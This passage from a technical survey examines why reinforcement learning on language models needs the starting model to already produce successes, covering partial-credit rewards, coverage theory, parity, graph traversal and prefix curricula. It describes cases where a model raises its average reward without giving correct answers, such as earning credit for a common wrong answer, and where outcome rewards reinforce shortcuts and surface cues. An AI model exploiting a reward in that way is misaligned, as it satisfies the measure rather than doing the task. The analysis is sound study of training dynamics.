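For the film line, the partial reward was 1 − D/n, where D is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the output into the target and n is the length of the longer string. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48% to 48.8%, compared with 10.0% with terminal reward, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.71%. The models that began at 0% stayed there. Partial reward also has a drawback near the end of learning, when fixing the last errors adds little reward. The line has 68 characters, so an output with one wrong letter still gets about 0.985. The raised copy of Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact line less often with this reward than with terminal reward.

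For the algebra problem, a 32-billion-parameter model acted as judge and looked for five steps in each solution:

- a correct algebraic set-up (0.05)
- the right relations between x and y (0.05)
- correct use of the bounds (0.10)
- the right count for at least one of the two cases (0.15)
- subtraction of the pair that both cases include (0.25)

The correct answer earned 1 regardless of the steps, and 118, the result of forgetting the double-counted pair, earned 0.6. An output lost 0.3 for repeating itself and 0.5 for leaving out the final answer box. Later steps carry more weight because, with equal credit, a model may stop after the first few.

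This reward took the unaltered model from 3.9% to 92.2%, slightly above the raised copy. Some of its solutions used valid routes that differed from the one in fine-tuning. Clay and colleagues present this as evidence in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning can add abilities. They say an accurate dense reward can teach behaviour that the starting model has almost no chance of producing.

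The runs don't support a claim that strong. The two models that partial credit rescued already succeeded occasionally before training, one about once in 200 attempts and the other once in 26. When 10,000 samples had included no success, partial credit failed too. The algebra model was trained and tested on the same single problem, so the result doesn't show whether it learned to solve such equations or only that one. The reward was also designed using the known solution and even the most likely wrong answer, so the model could have learned by imitation instead, as in token reversal.

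The suppressed copy is the most instructive failure. Its average reward under partial credit rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the right answer. Clay and colleagues interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. Completing all five steps without the correct answer earns 0.6, but so does answering 118. Either way, the model had earned nearly all the reward available without giving 117, the answer its fine-tuning had punished. To earn more, it would have had to sample 117, and partial credit for the steps does nothing to make that happen. This starting point is unusual, though, because an ordinary model that lacks a skill has not been trained against the answer.

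### Coverage

The probability of one sentence is easy to measure. For a whole set of tasks with many good answers, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

Here π̂ is the model, π is a distribution that gives good answers, x is a prompt, and y is an answer drawn from π. The profile is the share of answers drawn from π that are at least N times less likely under the model than under π, so a lower value means better coverage. In the film task, π always produces the line and the unaltered Qwen3-1.7B produces it 0.48% of the time, a ratio of 208. Its Cov_N is 1 for N up to 208 and 0 above that. The line will probably appear in several hundred samples but not in eight.

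Chen and colleagues prove their main link between coverage and performance for Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With a number of samples proportional to N, the reward lost compared with π is about Cov_N. Good coverage is sufficient for Best-of-N and, in the worst case, necessary. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

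Reinforcement learning is likely to struggle when the starting model rarely succeeds, because a prompt on which every sample fails gives no gradient. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi et al., 2026) adds that progress on easier prompts may carry over to harder ones, so the model may still learn to solve prompts with poor coverage at the start. The exact chance of success, π, is unknown, so researchers usually estimate coverage with pass@K, the share of prompts that the model solves at least once in K attempts.

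### Why next-token training helps more than its loss suggests

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the training text. Better training can lower cross-entropy only by reducing the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π̂) over answers. Coverage depends only on how often that logarithm exceeds log N. A few answers that are extremely unlikely under the model can therefore dominate the KL divergence while hardly affecting coverage.

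For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.001 and a learner sees 500 tosses, all tails, which happens about 61% of the time. The best fit to the data gives heads a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.001, because heads is the only outcome the fit misses.

Chen and colleagues first derive a general bound from the loss:

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

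This bound is valid but often useless. With a KL divergence of 5 for the whole sequence, it guarantees Cov_N ≤ 0.1 only once N reaches about 10^22. The divergence also tends to grow with length. In one constructed family of models, after training on n sequences of length H, the divergence is at least H/(4n) with probability at least one quarter, whatever the learning method. If the loss accurately predicted the number of samples needed to find a good answer, that number would grow exponentially with length.

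Their main theorem shows that coverage can improve much faster. For a simple model with d parameters that fits the training data as well as possible, Cov_N falls roughly in proportion to d/n and depends on sequence length only through logarithms. If a candidate model makes many good answers N times too rare, each of those answers in the training data adds at least about log N to its logarithmic loss, so the model is unlikely to be the best fit. In their experiments with paths through graphs, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to length, while coverage did not.

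Real pretraining only partly meets the theorem's conditions. The model family has to contain the true data distribution, and training has to find the best fit. The data must also contain good answers to the later tasks with reasonable probability, because fitting can't produce coverage of answers the corpus lacks. Chen and colleagues prove that, with ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a simplified model, coverage can still get worse with length, and that normalising the gradients removes this effect. In their graph experiments, coverage also got worse during parts of training while the loss kept falling.

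Malladi and colleagues based a training method on this mismatch. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of example answers that the model already produces easily, which can take probability away from other good answers. Their method skips the examples whose loss has fallen most since training began. On OLMo-3 7B, an open model, it raised pass@16 by up to 17 percentage points in coding. After identical GRPO training, models fine-tuned this way were up to 4 points more accurate on a single attempt. The gains varied, and pass@16 did not improve on one set of mathematics problems.

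### What cleverer exploration can and cannot save

Coverage matters less if learning is limited mainly by how many answers can be checked. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the answers that a learner sends to the checker separately from the answers that it samples from the model. They measure coverage by C, the largest ratio of the ideal policy's probability of giving an answer to the starting model's probability of giving it.

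A learner that only samples from its current policy and waits for a reward needs at least about min(C, e^(R/β)) checked answers, where R is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model. A learner that deliberately picks informative answers can learn from a number of checked answers that does not depend on C, which helps when people grade the answers. But every algorithm that samples its answers from the model must still draw at least about min(C, e^(R/β)) of them. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that draws a number of samples polynomial in C, so good coverage is enough in their setting, a model in which only the final layer learns.

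Feedback during the answer can reduce the number of checks needed. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a similar simplified model with one correct answer per prompt. With terminal reward, the number of checks grows like 1/α, where α is the starting model's chance of giving the correct answer, so a model that starts no better than guessing needs on the order of M^H checks. If a checker can confirm after every token that the answer is right so far, the worst case falls to about H × M, the same scaling as sequential credit in token reversal.

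Qwen3-1.7B has an average probability of 0.68 of producing each word of the film line correctly, so it needs about 208 attempts to produce the whole line by chance. With a checker after each word, it would need about 1.5 attempts per word, or 21 in all. The edit-distance reward was weaker than such a checker because it scored only finished outputs.

### How training can lose the coverage it started with

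A model can learn slowly even when it starts with good coverage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage as the average number of samples a model needs to produce one optimal answer, and constructs a problem where this number is at most 6 at the start. On this problem, REINFORCE with exact gradients eventually learns the optimal answer, but first makes it much rarer. Before the policy gets within ε of the highest possible reward, it passes through a stage where producing an optimal answer takes on the order of e^(constant/√ε) samples.

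The expected reward rises throughout because the policy moves towards answers that are good but not the best. If a penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak enough to let the policy reach a near-optimal reward, it is also too weak to stop the policy from moving towards these answers.

When rewards give partial credit, training can raise the average reward while lowering the chance of a correct answer. This can't happen with one prompt, a right-or-wrong reward and exact gradients, because the expected reward is then the chance of a correct answer. In the algebra problem, an answer of 118 earns 0.6 and can draw probability away from the correct answer, 117. The unaltered model got past that point, but the suppressed one did not.

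Huang and colleagues propose regularly resetting the reference model to the latest policy and penalising drift from it. The penalty can then be strong, because each stage only has to improve a little. They prove that versions of PPO and GRPO with these resets learn in a number of samples and steps that depends on the starting model's coverage. Their proofs again cover models in which only the final layer is trained.

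### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

If pretraining supplies the coverage, reinforcement learning should start to work at some point during pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) looked for that point by training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and applying GRPO to copies saved at intervals. Reinforcement learning already worked after 4 billion tokens, raising accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, it matched the usual method of imitating example solutions before applying reinforcement learning.

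Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, runs with some random seeds never improved, and the 18% comes from runs that did. Part of the gain may also come from better formatting, because the early copies could not reliably follow question-and-answer instructions and the reward included a term for formatting.

The pass@K of a saved copy of the model before reinforcement learning predicted its pass@K afterwards. Gains were weaker on harder competition-style problems, and Bansal and colleagues compared two ways to increase them. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining made the gain from reinforcement learning much larger. Quadrupling the model's size raised accuracy before and after training but hardly changed the gain. Sampling more outputs per prompt did not change the final result, which suggests that extra sampling helps mainly when successes are otherwise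 too rare for learning to start.

Other groups go further and add sampled reasoning to pretraining, before each next-token prediction. Bansal and colleagues left both objectives unchanged and varied only when reinforcement learning began.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the trade-off between pretraining and reinforcement learning in chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on sample lines of play, and then trained them with GRPO on puzzles that gave a reward only if every move was correct. The loss at the end of pretraining predicted the success rate after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A 1-billion-parameter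 model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

This makes it possible to ask how to divide a fixed compute budget. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share for reinforcement learning was 5% at small budgets and 32% at large ones. When compute was scarce, it was best to use nearly all of it to make correct solutions more likely before reinforcement learning began.

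## Addition, parity and graph traversal: learning intermediate steps from final answers

In token reversal, the input determines every output token, so a reward of 1 means that every token was right. A model using chain of thought chooses its own intermediate text, and only the final answer is checked. Success is less rare because many chains can lead to the same answer and the model can recover from a mistake, but each success is less informative because the chain may contain errors or end in a lucky guess. The model also chooses how much to write, whereas in reversal the input sets the length.

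Reversal therefore tests exploration but involves little credit assignment. Yes-or-no questions are nearly the opposite. A model that answers them at random is right half the time, so all eight answers in a group are wrong in only about one group in 256. Rewarded outputs are easy to find, but it is hard to work out which intermediate steps, if any, made the answer right.

### The task-advantage ratio

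*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) treats a chain of thought as a series of S choices. At each step the model picks one operation from a fixed set, and that operation determines the next token from the text so far. The model can already carry out every operation, and training only changes how often it picks each one at each step. The reward is 1 or 0 for the finished output.

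They define the task-advantage ratio of an operation at a given step as

ρ = P(success | the model picks the operation) / P(success | the model picks another one)

They illustrate such a task with long addition, though they do not train a model on it. Take 47 + 38. After writing the 5 in the units column, the model can add the tens digits with the carry, which gives 8, or without it, which gives 7. With random digits, the units column produces a carry 45% of the time, so a model that always leaves out the carry still gets the tens column right 55% of the time. If the rest of the sum is right, the ratio for including the carry is 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

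Barzilai and colleagues train only on successful outputs. The average change in an operation's score is then proportional to

P(operation | success) − P(operation)

which is the operation's share among successful outputs minus its share among all outputs. Suppose the model includes the carry half the time. It gets 77.5% of sums right, and 64.5% of those include the carry, so the update pushes that operation up in proportion to 0.145 and pushes the other down by the same amount. By Bayes' rule, the difference equals

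P(operation | success) × (1 − P(operation)) × (1 − 1/ρ)

The first two factors are never negative, so the update raises the operation's probability when ρ is above 1 and lowers it when ρ is below 1. No one has to label the carry as important. But the update reinforces any operation that correlates with success, even if it is unsound.

In token reversal, one wrong token makes success impossible, so the ratio is infinite for the right token and zero for every other token. This makes credit assignment as easy as possible, although success is rarer in only a few other tasks.

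The ordinary policy gradient multiplies the same difference by p, the model's chance of success. This leaves the direction unchanged, but a small p slows learning, as it did in earlier sections.

### Updates grow with the square of the length, but the search can grow exponentially

The main theorem needs a margin α. At every step, the right operation must have a ratio of at least 1 + α and every other operation a ratio below 1. This has to hold for the starting model and for any policy that picks the right operations at least as often. The number of updates needed to succeed with probability 1 − ε is then at most of order

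(1 + 1/α) × S² × log(S/m) / m²

where m is the smaller of ε and the starting model's lowest probability of picking the right operation at any step.

The square comes from two effects that multiply. For a chain of S steps to succeed with probability 1 − ε, each step can go wrong only about ε/S of the time. The proof therefore uses a learning rate proportional to 1/S, so that one unlucky batch cannot undo a step the model has already learned. The gradient that reinforces each correct operation also shrinks as the operation's probability approaches 1, and by the end it is proportional to 1/S as well.

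Whether the margin persists in long chains depends on the task. Barzilai and colleagues consider tasks in which each wrong choice still leaves a probability λ of reaching the right answer, independently of the other steps. The margin is (1 − λ)/λ at any chain length. Long addition roughly fits this description. The chance that a column needs no carry stays between 0.5 and 0.6 however many digits the numbers have, so the margin stays above about 0.67.

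The theorem counts updates, and its training procedure resamples each prompt until it gets a correct answer. The count therefore leaves out the cost of finding those answers. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the starting model picks the right operation half the time, so that each step keeps the chain alive with probability 0.75:

| Steps S | Updates, relative to ten steps (ignoring logarithms) | Attempts per success at the start |
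|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 18 |
| 20 | 4 | 315 |
| 50 | 25 | 1.8 million |
| 100 | 100 | 3.1 trillion |

The proof also uses batches that grow with S², so the total number of successful outputs grows roughly like S⁴. Finding successful outputs takes fewer attempts later in training. Once the model picks the right operation 95% of the time, a 100-step chain succeeds about once in 13 attempts. But the first update needs successes from the untrained policy. The theorem is best read as a statement about credit assignment. Length is not a serious obstacle to learning from successful outputs once the model produces them, but whether it produces them at the start depends on its coverage.

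This setting differs from a real language model in several ways. The chain has a fixed length, and the right operation at each step is the same for every prompt. The policy chooses each operation based only on its position in the chain, and choices at different steps do not interfere with each other. A model solving a word problem has to choose its next step based on the content of the problem, and it may not be able to carry out every step reliably.

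Barzilai and colleagues argue that real reasoning problems probably have a positive margin, since language models often reach a right answer despite some wrong steps but do better with fewer of them. They leave open how to measure the ratio in a real model. One could sample many continuations of a partial solution with and without a given step, which takes a lot of compute but is not difficult.

### A wrong method that often works

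When the ratio favours the wrong operation, more samples do not help. Barzilai and colleagues construct a small example in which the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the model writes two tokens, each 1 or 2. The checker accepts 1 1 after either prompt and 2 2 only after the prompt 1, so writing 1 1 is always right and writing 2 2 is right half the time.

Let p be the probability of writing 1 at each position. A 1 in one position leads to success if the other token is also 1, which has probability p. A 2 leads to success if the other token is also 2 and the prompt was 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for writing 1 is therefore

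ρ = 2p / (1 − p)

This is above 1 only if p is above 1/3. A model that starts with p above 1/3 learns the perfect method, and one that starts below 1/3 converges to writing 2 every time, which succeeds 50% of the time.

A model with p = 0.3 fails because most of its early rewards come from the inferior method. Successes are not rare, since the model earns a reward in about a third of its attempts from the start. Noise does not cause the failure either, because the proof assumes unlimited batches.

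Real answer checkers can also reward unsound methods. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares rewards for steps and for outcomes in small language models, notes that training on outcomes alone can teach a model to use memorised patterns and surface cues unrelated to correct reasoning. Multiple-choice tests are an obvious example. Whether a model learns such shortcuts depends on how often it already uses the sound method. This dependence is unusually sharp in the two-token example because the two positions must agree.

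### Parity and partly correct chains

The parity of a string of bits is whether the number of ones is even or odd. In the harder version, only some positions count and the learner does not know which. Barzilai and colleagues let the model go through d bits from left to right and choose whether to include each one in a running parity. The reward depends only on the final parity.

A chain with all d choices right always gives the right answer. A chain with even one wrong choice computes the parity of a different set of bits. Over random inputs, the parities of two different sets agree exactly half the time. Nine right choices out of ten are therefore worth no more than a coin toss, and a right choice at one step pays off only if the other d − 1 are right too. For a model that starts by choosing at random:

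- P(success | right choice at one step) = ½ × (1 + 1/2^(d−1))
- P(success | wrong choice at that step) = ½

For ten bits, these are 50.1% and 50%. The margin α is 1/512, and it halves with every additional bit. The bound on the number of updates contains 1/α, so it grows exponentially with the length of the string. It takes about a million tosses to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.1% of the time.

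Successes are common in parity, unlike in token reversal with a single reward at the end, but they contain almost no information about the steps. A missed carry in addition, by contrast, lowers the chance of a correct answer by about the same factor regardless of the other columns, so a partly correct policy already has something to learn from.

*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that does not depend on how the model writes its chain of thought. There are 2^d possible parity functions on d bits, one for each set of positions. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the variance of the exact policy gradient across these functions is at most M/2^d, where M bounds how sensitive the model's output is to its weights. For 50 bits, the update is almost the same whichever function the model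 is supposed to learn, and any training noise hides the difference.

Barzilai and colleagues think that exponential rates like this are unlikely in practice, because a wrong step in ordinary reasoning usually makes a right final answer less likely. That seems reasonable for arithmetic, but less obvious for a true-or-false question at the end of a long derivation, where a model that has made a mistake along the way still scores 50%. Even there, the advantage of correct steps would seldom be as small as in parity, which is hard because a partly correct method does no better than guessing.

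### Parity when the training data contain some worked chains

Parity becomes easy if the model already knows how to write out the running result. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on strings of up to 50 bits in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. In their version the parity depends on every bit, though the model has to discover this. Some training examples were long, giving the running parity after each bit and ending with the answer, and the rest were short, giving only the answer. Each step of a long example combines one bit with the previous result, which a transformer learns quickly. In a short example the model has to compute the whole parity in one step, which it practically never learns to do at this length.

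With 50 bits and long chains in a quarter of the data, the model's accuracy stayed near 50% throughout pretraining, even after millions of sequences. Tsilivis and colleagues measured this with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. When they sampled from the model's probabilities instead, accuracy was about 62.5%. The model had in fact learned the long method. It wrote a long and correct chain a quarter of the time, matching the data, and a short guess the rest of the time:

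accuracy = 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%

Greedy decoding hides this knowledge. A long chain begins by repeating the first bit, and a short guess has the same value half the time. If s is the share of long chains, then after writing that first token the model continues with probability 2s/(1 + s) and stops with probability (1 − s)/(1 + s). For s = 0.25, these are 40% and 60%, so the greedy choice is to stop and give the first bit as the answer. Continuing becomes the more probable choice only when s exceeds 1/3, and the experiments showed the same threshold. (The one-third in the two-token example concerns which method training reinforces, and this one concerns only decoding.)

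Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, using GRPO with a reward that depended only on the last token. After a small number of samples, greedy accuracy rose from about 50% to 100%, and the typical output lengthened from 1 token to 50.

The mechanism is a simple case of the task-advantage ratio. A long chain is right every time and a short guess half the time, so writing a long chain has a ratio of 2, whatever the number of bits. If the trainer keeps only correct outputs and refits the model to them, the odds of a long chain double in every round:

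s_new = 2s / (1 + s)

| Share of long chains in pretraining | Rounds until it exceeds one third |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1 |
| 10% | 3 |
| 1% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 9 |
| 1 in a million | 19 |

This also explains why the outputs become longer. The trainer does not reward length itself, but long outputs are correct more often, so they make up a growing share of the rewarded outputs.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove these results for a simplified model made of linear predictors, which is trained on its own correct outputs with a reward that checks the whole chain. In this setting, the model learns parity through pretraining followed by reinforcement learning in a number of steps polynomial in d, as long as the share of long chains does not shrink exponentially with d. Each round in the table needs enough samples to include some long chains, so if long chains make up one in a million samples, the first rounds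 would be slow even though there are only 19 rounds in total.

Reinforcement learning here chooses between two ways of answering that the model already has. The model makes this choice once, near the start of the output, so needing 50 steps is not an obstacle. It learned the steps in pretraining. When Tsilivis and colleagues started reinforcement learning too early, before the model had learned the long chains properly, outputs could become longer without becoming correct. One of their algorithms, which learns only from successes, was also unstable when it sampled at a high temperature and was rewarded for the last token alone. With only 11 or 12 bits, long enough pretraining solved the task without any reinforcement learning.

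They repeated the design on multiplication, where a short guess is almost never right, using long examples that worked through the school method. When a tenth or a quarter of the examples were long, greedy accuracy on two five-digit numbers was close to 0% in pretraining, and reinforcement learning raised it to nearly 100%. Judged by greedy accuracy alone, this would look like a new ability. For seven-digit numbers with a tenth of the examples long, the model did not learn the long method in any of three runs, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify.

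In the test closest to a real training pipeline, Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K with the reasoning removed from 95% of the example solutions. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model fine-tuned on full solutions. With GRPO, the model quickly caught up while its answers grew longer, then surpassed the one trained on full solutions.

That later gain fits the parity account less well, because the outputs no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the model was drawing on its original pretraining data. They also assume that the worked chains in the data are correct. Web text contains many wrong ones, and the researchers leave the effect of such noise to future work.

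### Following a chain through a graph

Pretraining supplied whole chains of steps in the parity experiments. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model can assemble a long chain when it starts with only a weak tendency to take the right kind of step.

Their input is a jumbled list of arrows that link points into two separate chains of n points each, followed by a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It writes one point at a time, and the output ends when it writes the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 if that point is the correct one, so a guess is right half the time, as in parity.

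Ran-Milo and colleagues prove, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that a transformer with any fixed number of layers cannot solve this task reliably in one step once the chains are long enough. A single layer is enough if the model may write intermediate points, because at each step it only has to attend to the arrow leaving the current point and write where that arrow leads.

A model can earn nearly the full reward without using this method. With different weights, it wanders along its chain, mostly backwards and sometimes forwards, and almost never leaves it. It eventually reaches the right end, but the walk can be arbitrarily long.

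#### Which training examples matter

An example's difficulty is the distance from its starting point to the end of the chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that the outcome of training depends on whether the data include easy examples.

If a share c of the examples start within a constant number of steps of the end, the model learns, in training time of order n²/(cε²), to step forwards with probability at least 1 − ε at every point. This rule works from any starting point, including ones much further from the end than those easy examples.

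If every example starts at a distance proportional to n, the model's output distribution stays within ε of where it began for a training time of order ε² × e^(κn), where κ is a positive constant that does not depend on n.

The reason is that an untrained model loses its way. At each point it may jump to somewhere else in the graph, and by the symmetry of the set-up a model that has made such a jump is equally likely to end on either chain. Let h be the chance of at least one jump before the output ends. Then

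P(success) = (1 − h) × P(success without a jump) + h/2

Suppose the model jumps with probability 0.2 at each step, and that a walk always ends correctly if it has no jumps and half the time if it has any. From two steps away, 64% of walks have no jumps and the model succeeds 82% of the time. From thirty steps away, only 0.12% have no jumps and the success rate is 50.06%. A better first step hardly changes the reward, because a later jump will almost certainly make it irrelevant. Parity has the same problem, but here the designer can avoid it by starting walks nearer the end.

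Short examples help with long ones because the model uses the same weights at every point. A model that learns to follow an arrow two steps from the end can therefore follow one anywhere. In one experiment with chains of 12 points, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained a transformer only on starting points at most four steps from the end, and it solved every test example, including those that needed eleven steps.

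Token reversal with one reward at the end could benefit from the same arrangement, since a model can learn on short sequences the copying rule it needs for long ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a multi-step task with rewards for the outcome only. It finds that training moves from easy to hard problems by itself when the data cover the range of difficulty, but plateaus where there are large gaps. The next section covers how to choose and order easier problems.

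#### How far the proof reaches

The proof makes strong assumptions. The transformer has one layer with linear attention, and training changes only its attention weights, using the exact gradient without sampling. The starting model treats all points alike and never repeats the point it has just written. It also already steps forwards somewhat more often than backwards, which stands in for pretraining. The positive result also requires that no examples have intermediate difficulty, a condition that Ran-Milo and colleagues believe is an artefact of the proof.

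Experiments without most of these simplifications, including some with sampled gradients and all weights trained, showed the same behaviour. The negative result uses exact gradients, so larger batches would not help the model that sees only hard examples.

They also tested the idea on language models. Each problem was a set of equations defining variables in terms of other variables, with a question about one of them, and a complexity number measured how much reasoning the answer needed. The reward depended on the final answer and its format. One model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model. The other was a smaller-scale test in which the model had first trained on worked solutions to simpler problems of the same kind. Both took their final test on problems of the highest complexity only, 15 for Qwen and 20 for the other:

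| Training problems | Qwen, tested at 15 | Model pretrained on the task, tested at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest complexity only | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| All levels up to the highest | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Easier levels only (up to 10 and up to 17) | 91.6% | 78.7% |

Training only on easier problems worked much better than training on the test problems themselves. Including easy examples still helped when the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget were kept the same. The pattern was the same with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

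Ran-Milo and colleagues describe training on hard problems alone as a complete failure, which seems too strong. The answers are not binary, so 52.9% is far better than guessing, and the theorem would predict no improvement over the starting model. A 15-step problem may be too short for the exponential effect to appear in a model that makes few mistakes per step.

Training only on easy problems can also be insufficient. In an earlier version of the experiment, a model trained on problems of at most four steps scored 1.2% on problems needing fourteen. Only 7.3% of its answers followed the required format, so the low score was partly due to formatting errors.

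Ran-Milo and colleagues restricted the equations to a single chain of dependencies and examined 100 correct solutions. In 98 of them, the model traced the chain back from the question and then calculated forwards. The reward did not specify this method. But it is the natural method for the task, and an instruction-tuned model has surely seen something like it before, so the finding is weaker evidence for a general bias towards efficient reasoning than the theorem about graphs is.

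### Rewarding each step

An alternative is to check the steps as well as the answer. Lyu and colleagues analyse this for parity, AND and OR, where only k of the d input bits affect the answer. Their one-layer transformer combines bits in pairs. With eight relevant bits, the first round produces four results, the second produces two, and the third produces the answer. After each round, the model receives a reward for each correct result.

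One update that uses the sign of the exact gradient and a large enough learning rate is then provably enough to learn all the rounds at once.

The model learns the rounds together because the checker checks the second round against what the model wrote in the first, even if that was wrong. The model can therefore learn to combine the right two values in the second round while it still makes errors in the first. If the checker instead compares every round with the one correct chain, the model gets useful feedback on a later round only after the earlier ones are right, so it learns one round at a time. Lyu and colleagues prove that a model also learns this way in supervised training when it builds on its own earlier outputs and the labels come from the correct chain.

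The speed depends on information supplied in advance. Grading the first round requires knowing which bits count, which is what the model was supposed to learn. The transformer also starts with a mask that limits each round to reading the round before it, and an activation function chosen to suit the target function. As with partial credit in reversal, a developer who knows this much could use imitation instead.

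How much step rewards help depends on the margin. In parity with unknown positions, they reduce the number of updates needed from exponential to one. In tasks like long addition, rewarding the final answer already favours the right step, so step rewards would mainly shorten the search for the first successes. In the experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues, a reward for the last token was enough because the model could already write the chain.

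Barzilai and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) that, in some settings, learning from outcomes is harder than learning with supervised steps by at most a factor polynomial in the length. Parity shows why such a result cannot hold for every gradient-based learner.

Evidence from real mathematics problems is more mixed. Uesato and colleagues (2022), cited by Lyu and colleagues, found that a low rate of reasoning errors, as opposed to final-answer errors, requires feedback on the process. But natural-language steps have no exact checker like the one for parity. *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes a way to combine process and final-answer rewards in GRPO, warns that process reward models can be biased or badly calibrated. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, step rewards can also make training unstable, and they can produce needlessly long chains unless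 something else limits the length.

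## Starting from part of a correct solution

Step rewards give a model feedback along the way, but the model still has to find the whole solution. A trainer who already has a worked solution can shorten the search by giving the model the beginning and having it write the rest. The reward can still depend only on the final answer.

In token reversal with 20 binary tokens and one reward at the end, an untrained model needs about a million (2^20) attempts per success. If the trainer reveals the first 19 tokens, the model has to guess only the last one and succeeds about half the time. Once it has learned that token, the trainer reveals only 18, and the model again has one new token to guess. After 20 such stages, the model can write the whole sequence alone, and finding every token once takes about 40 attempts in total. As with partial credit, this count leaves out the repetition needed to learn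 each token.

The count stays at two attempts per stage only if the model masters each stage before the next begins. The table gives the attempts per success under three assumptions about the tokens the model has already practised.

| Tokens revealed | Tokens left to write | Nothing learned yet | Practised tokens 90% right | Practised tokens always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
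| 18 | 2 | 4 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 15 | 5 | 32 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 5.2 | 2 |
| 0 | 20 | about 1.05 million | 14.8 | 2 |

Even if the model masters each stage imperfectly, at 90% accuracy, the 20 stages together take only about 130 attempts. The bigger assumption is that someone has a correct solution to reveal. A trainer who has one could also train the model to imitate it, so revealing a prefix makes most sense for problems with many correct solutions, where the model can finish differently from the solution it was shown.

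### Fixed stages, mixtures and adaptive prefixes

In 2018, Salimans and Chen used this method to teach a program to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a single demonstration, starting it near the end of the demonstration and then from progressively earlier points. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to Meta's language model Llama2-7B. They fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, cut each solution at five or six points, and trained the model with PPO, first from the cuts nearest the end and then from earlier ones. They argue that when reaching a reward takes N reasoning steps, this method makes learning time grow linearly with N instead of exponentially.

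This staged version did only slightly better than reinforcement learning from the start of each problem. Across eight tasks in mathematics, logic and reading, average accuracy was 60.2% after fine-tuning alone, 61.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 62.8% with the staged version. Test accuracy dropped sharply whenever training moved to a new stage, and Xi and colleagues suspect the model overfitted to the simple patterns of the early stages. Their final method, which trains on all starting points at once, reached 65.6%.

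The small gain from stages is consistent with the arithmetic. After fine-tuning, the model already solved 42% of the GSM8K problems, so it needed only two or three attempts per success without help, and the exponential had little effect.

In the mixed version, removing the hardest starting points hurt performance the most, while removing the easiest made little difference. Xi and colleagues also tried giving larger rewards for success from harder starting points. On the three tasks they tested, this lowered average accuracy from 63.8% to between 58.7% and 60.0%.

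A fixed set of cuts is the same for short and long problems. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaBack, which adjusts the prefix separately for each problem. AdaBack keeps a range for the share of the solution to reveal, initially 0 to 1, and draws a share from it at random each time the problem comes up. If it draws 0.6 and at least half of the group's answers earn the reward, the next draw is between 0 and 0.6. If fewer do, the next draw is between 0.6 and the current upper limit. The search therefore settles where about half of the group succeeds, which is also where a GRPO group provides the most signal. Success thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 gave similar final results.

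The other methods fail on a constructed task whose input is a string of bits, X₁ to X_L. For each Xᵢ the model writes two bits, Yᵢ and Zᵢ. It may choose Yᵢ freely, but Zᵢ must be the parity of Xᵢ, Yᵢ and the previous Z. For the input 1 0 1, a model that picks 0, 1 and 1 for its free bits must write 0 1, then 1 0, then 1 0. Each choice of the free bits gives one correct output, so 2^L of the 2^(2L) possible outputs are correct. A random guess therefore succeeds with probability 2^(−L), which is 1 in 65,536 for L = 16.

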